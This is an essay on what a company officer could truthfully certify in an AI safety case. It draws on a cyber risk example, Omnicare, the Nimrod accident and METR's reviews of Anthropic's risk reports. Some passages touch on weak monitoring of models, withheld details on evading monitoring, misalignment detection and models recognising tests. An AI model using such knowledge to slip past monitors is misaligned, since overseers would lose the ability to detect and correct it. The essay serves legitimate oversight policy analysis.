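An officer can sign that a model scored 31% on a test because someone else can check the number. But a test log alone can't confirm that a safety case reaches the right conclusion, so a law requiring a signed safety case has to specify what the signer is vouching for.

### A small safety case

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, examine the claim that releasing a model "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Two smaller claims support it. One is that the model wouldn't help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks in any realistic setting, even without safeguards. The other is that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. A developer might defend the first of these as follows, with invented figures:

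| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks |
| Argument | It rarely breaks into a network by itself, and it makes amateurs little better at doing so |
| Evidence | It completed 2 of 40 simulated break-ins. In a trial, 4 of 15 amateurs succeeded with the model and 3 of 15 without it |
| Remaining doubt | Real attackers may have better tools, and the trial was small |

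Someone who reads only the claim learns that the developer is satisfied. A reviewer with the whole file can see that the trial is weak evidence, because 15 people in each group would probably be too few to detect even a doubling of the success rate. The transcripts might also show that nine of the 38 failed break-ins ended when a tool timed out one step from the finish, so the claim could be wrong even if every number in the table is accurate.

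Sometimes the argument is missing altogether. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticizes the published template that Barrett and colleagues used because it supports the claim about new kinds of attack directly with evidence, without an argument for why that evidence is enough. An officer could truthfully certify all of the evidence without noticing that the argument was missing.

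### Five things an officer could sign

| Statement | How someone could prove it false |
|---|---|
| The evidence is authentic | Compare it with the original records |
| The file includes all known evidence against the conclusion | Find a missing item and show that the company knew about it |
| The company followed its stated process | Find a step it skipped, if the process is specific enough |
| The officer believes the conclusion | Find messages or testimony showing that she didn't |
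| The model is safe | Usually impossible, unless "safe" has a precise meaning |

Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which resembles a safety case, shows the difference between a wrong fact and a weak argument. The report concluded that Anthropic's models posed very little risk of catastrophe from automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) found that Anthropic's summary of the survey had counted one missing answer as a negative one. Anyone with the survey responses could prove that mistake, and an officer who had certified the summary would have certified a false statement.

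METR also objected that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to reveal much about the overall risk. This criticism of the argument would apply even if Anthropic had counted every answer correctly. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of evidence that had emerged since the model's release. It said it would probably have disagreed if the report had been its only evidence.

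A statement about process can be false even when the signer believes it. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people make biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An officer who had certified in February 2026 that the filters covered all use would have been wrong, perhaps in good faith. The statement would still have been useful because it was specific enough to disprove.

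The claim that a model is safe is hard to prove or disprove. Suppose an officer signs that the chance of a catastrophe is below 1% a year. A catastrophe the next year wouldn't prove her wrong, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Ten years without one wouldn't confirm her estimate, since there would be about a 60% chance of that even if the true risk were 5% a year.

### When an opinion can be misleading

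The same problem arises in US securities law, because companies often tell investors what they believe. When Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, sold shares in 2005, it said it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over payments from drug makers, and investors argued that the statement was false. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong.

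The Court said investors could still challenge an opinion if the speaker didn't hold it, if it contained a false fact, or if the company left out facts about the basis for the opinion whose omission made it misleading. For example, investors who read "we believe our conduct is lawful" will probably assume the company has asked a lawyer. If it hasn't, or if it knows the government disagrees, the statement can mislead them even though the company believes it.

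In the cyber example, an officer might sign, "We believe the model is safe to release because it failed every simulated break-in." The belief may be sincere, but the stated reason is false, because the model succeeded twice. If she leaves out the reason, she could still mislead readers by omitting that an outside evaluator reached the opposite conclusion.

The Court didn't require companies to mention every doubt, and thought a company could leave out one junior lawyer's concerns if six senior colleagues had approved the conduct. That rule is less suitable for AI safety, where a junior engineer may be the only person who read the transcripts. A certificate could be stricter and require the file to include every recorded disagreement about the conclusion.

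*Omnicare* interpreted a law about documents for selling shares, so courts wouldn't have to apply the ruling to AI safety statements. But California also bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and a court applying that ban could find *Omnicare*'s reasoning useful. The Court also warned that an investor must identify particular facts the company left out, and that this is hard. It would be at least as hard for someone challenging an AI developer without having seen its safety case.

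### How small doubts add up

An officer could state how confident she is instead of using the word "safe". Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate a confidence level for a small part of the cyber safety case. That part had seven components that all had to hold, so to be 95% confident in the overall claim, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component.

If a safety case has seven independent components, 99.3% confidence in each multiplies to about 95% overall. A more cautious method adds up the doubts, and seven doubts of 0.7% each also leave about 95%. With 95% confidence in each component, multiplication gives only about 70% overall. A full safety case may have dozens of components, and with 50 of them, even 99.3% confidence in each would leave about 70%.

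A developer can make a stronger case for a claim by giving several separate arguments for it. If two independent arguments each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is only 1%. Anthropic does something similar in its August 2026 risk report. It claims that severe, unknown misalignment affecting its models' behavior across the board is "very unlikely", and supports this with weaker claims, two of which are only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely".

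Combining weaker arguments is reasonable if they are unlikely to all fail for the same reason. But one of Anthropic's supporting claims relies on experience with earlier models, and another relies on tests of the current ones. If the tests tend to miss a certain kind of misalignment, Anthropic may have missed it in the earlier models as well. A reviewer can look for this overlap in the supporting claims, but not in the conclusion "very unlikely" alone.

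Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put credible numbers on confidence in a safety case. They tried using AI models as a panel of experts who estimate probabilities, which makes the process easier to repeat but doesn't ensure that the estimates are right. They still thought trying to quantify confidence was worthwhile because it forces a developer to find the weakest parts of its case. They also recommend bringing in outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws.

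It is also hard to hold an officer accountable for a stated probability. If a weather forecaster is 95% confident in each of 1,000 forecasts, about 50 should be wrong, and anyone can count them. A frontier developer releases only a few major models a year and hopes the event it is forecasting never happens. An officer who signs that she is 95% confident a model is safe gives more information than one who signs only that it is safe, but her claim is hardly easier to disprove.

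### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force surveillance plane, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a hot air duct. The plane had a safety case, which several organizations had approved.

BAE Systems, which was responsible for the plane's design, did most of the work on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. A Ministry of Defence team managed the project and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defense technology company, was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish".

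Haddon-Cave found that people had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so they treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm what they already believed. BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that it had finished the job. The safety case listed the danger of fire near the hot duct, but the ministry's team wrongly rated it as tolerable.

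QinetiQ was supposed to catch such mistakes, but according to the review, it supported signing off the work without having read BAE's reports. Its approval made it look as if three organizations had checked the safety case, when each had reason to think that someone else was reading it carefully.

After the accident, the signatures and meeting records let Haddon-Cave trace who had accepted what, and he named and criticized individuals at all three organizations. But most of the people who approved the safety case seem to have believed that the plane was safe, so a penalty for lying would have done little to change their minds. They would have found it much harder to sign a statement listing the open hazards, or the reports each reviewer had read.

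The review recommended a separate, stronger airworthiness regulator and clearer personal responsibility for safety. The ministry created the Military Aviation Authority in 2010 and made senior officers, called duty holders, personally answerable for risks to life. Haddon-Cave also wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand and written with the people who operate the aircraft. He suggested calling them "risk cases" to discourage people from assuming from the start that the aircraft is safe.

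Feakins and colleagues say that the ministry later considered risk cases and rejected them. They criticize an influential AI proposal to review a risk case alongside the developer's safety case, because risk cases were meant to replace safety cases. Their point about the history is fair, but it doesn't show that the AI proposal is bad. An outsider who writes the strongest case against release could find problems that the developer doesn't want to find. Barrett and colleagues want outside challengers to do much the same job.

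### More than a document for release day

More broadly, Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for mostly treating a safety case as an argument that a finished model is safe to release. In aviation and other established industries, engineers build the safety case throughout a system's life, from the first design decisions to retirement. This criticism affects what an officer should sign.

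By the time engineers test an aircraft engine, they have already reduced the chance of failure at many stages, so the tests are only one part of the evidence that it is safe. If an AI developer trains a model, looks for dangerous behavior and finds none, its argument depends heavily on the tests being good enough to find it. In a fuller safety case, the developer would also explain why it chose its training methods and data, and which safer options it turned down.

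An officer signing an attestation can know a good deal about those earlier decisions. For example, a reviewer can check the claim "We removed these categories of biological data before training." That claim may support the conclusion better than another reassuring test result, especially if the model can recognize tests.

A record of careful decisions gives less assurance in AI than in aviation, where, as Seth and Sankarapu note, engineers understand failures better. Feakins and colleagues warn that a badly done safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that approves what the company already wanted to do. A requirement to document every stage could make this problem worse if nobody reads the documents critically.

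### What METR read at Anthropic

Anthropic published another risk report on 14 August 2026, covering the period up to 15 July. It raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". METR then reviewed that part of the report, providing a rare assessment of a safety argument by a reviewer with more of the evidence than the public has.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR had more material for some earlier reviews. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also drew on interviews, written answers and a draft of Anthropic's internal review. In March 2026, METR read five passages omitted from the public version of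 another report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR, 2026).

In the October review, METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. The reason matters because an argument from limited abilities gets weaker with each more capable model, while one from strong safeguards might last longer. An officer's signature under "the risk is low" wouldn't show which argument the claim rested on.

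Jurkovic and colleagues also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk, but they could still agree that the risk was low.

The internal version included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had a plausible reason to withhold some details, since explaining how to evade monitoring could help a misaligned model or an attacker. But the omissions gave public readers a more favorable picture than METR had, even if every published sentence was true.

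In a certificate, the officer could attest that the withheld material wouldn't make a reasonable reader less confident in the report's conclusions, or say in general terms where it would. METR's reaction suggests that Anthropic would have had to do the second for its monitoring.

Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed only some wording and minor points of method after hearing Anthropic's comments. METR told readers this, and without that statement they couldn't have distinguished a mild review from a censored one.

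### More access and more redactions

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants evaluators to see the safety evidence it can't make public and to publish their reasoning.

The first results came in November, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred, and included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

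That table shows the public how much of METR's conclusion they have to take on trust, though it doesn't let them check the reasoning. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second reviewer with the same access might therefore disagree, which is a good reason to let more than one organization read the file.

The same project produced METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The evidence left room for both views, so an officer could have honestly attested that the models hadn't crossed it.

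A developer's public assessment can differ from its private one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly said AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just under two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

Under the reasoning in *Omnicare*, the public sentence might be misleading because it sounds more certain than the company was. Anthropic could reply that the sentence matched its best estimate, which it thought was more likely too high than too low. A court could reasonably accept either argument. But METR could tell readers what the private version added, which they would not have learned from a certificate that Anthropic believed its public sentence.

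### Who approves a risk report

Many people may contribute to a risk report without having authority to release the model. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) lists four authors and two internal reviewers.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of mid-2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were sufficient. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the reports behind it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the directors. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and has revised it repeatedly, reaching version 3.4 in July 2026.

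The trust can request an outside review of a risk report, but it hadn't requested one for the August report, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*. The August report also contains a review by Anthropic's model, Claude. Such a review may turn up useful criticisms, but a model can't take legal responsibility for them, and here Claude was reviewing an argument about whether models like itself are trustworthy.

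A company can change a voluntary approval process whenever it likes, unless a law fixes who has to sign.

### Facts for the officer, argument for the reviewer

The officer who decides on the release could sign five statements:

1. The records in the file are authentic, and the index lists all of them.
2. The file includes every test result, incident and recorded disagreement known to the company that counts substantially against the conclusion.
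3. The company followed its written process, except where the file says otherwise.
4. The public version describes, at least in general terms, any withheld material that would make a reasonable reader less confident.
5. I have read the reviewer's report, and I have decided to release the model for the reasons given here.

The first four are claims about facts or completeness that later evidence could disprove. "Substantially" leaves some room for argument in the second, but without that word the company might overwhelm the reviewer with trivial doubts. The officer could also list the ten strongest pieces of evidence against her conclusion, which would make it harder to hide an important one deep in a long document.

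The fifth statement makes the officer responsible for the decision without requiring her to swear that the model is safe. If the reviewer warned her about a problem, she can't later say that nobody told her. She may still disagree with the reviewer, but she must write down her reasons before anyone knows how the release will turn out.

The reviewer's job is to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and to say which steps are weak and which of the company's assurances nobody has checked. A reviewer can agree with the conclusion while rejecting part of the argument for it, as METR did in October. A form with only "pass" and "fail" would not record that distinction.

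Reviewers should also have to sign a list of the documents they read. A reviewer can make an honest mistake about whether a safety case is convincing, and nobody may ever be able to prove that judgment wrong, but a list of documents is easy to check. QinetiQ, for example, would have had trouble producing one for the Nimrod safety case.
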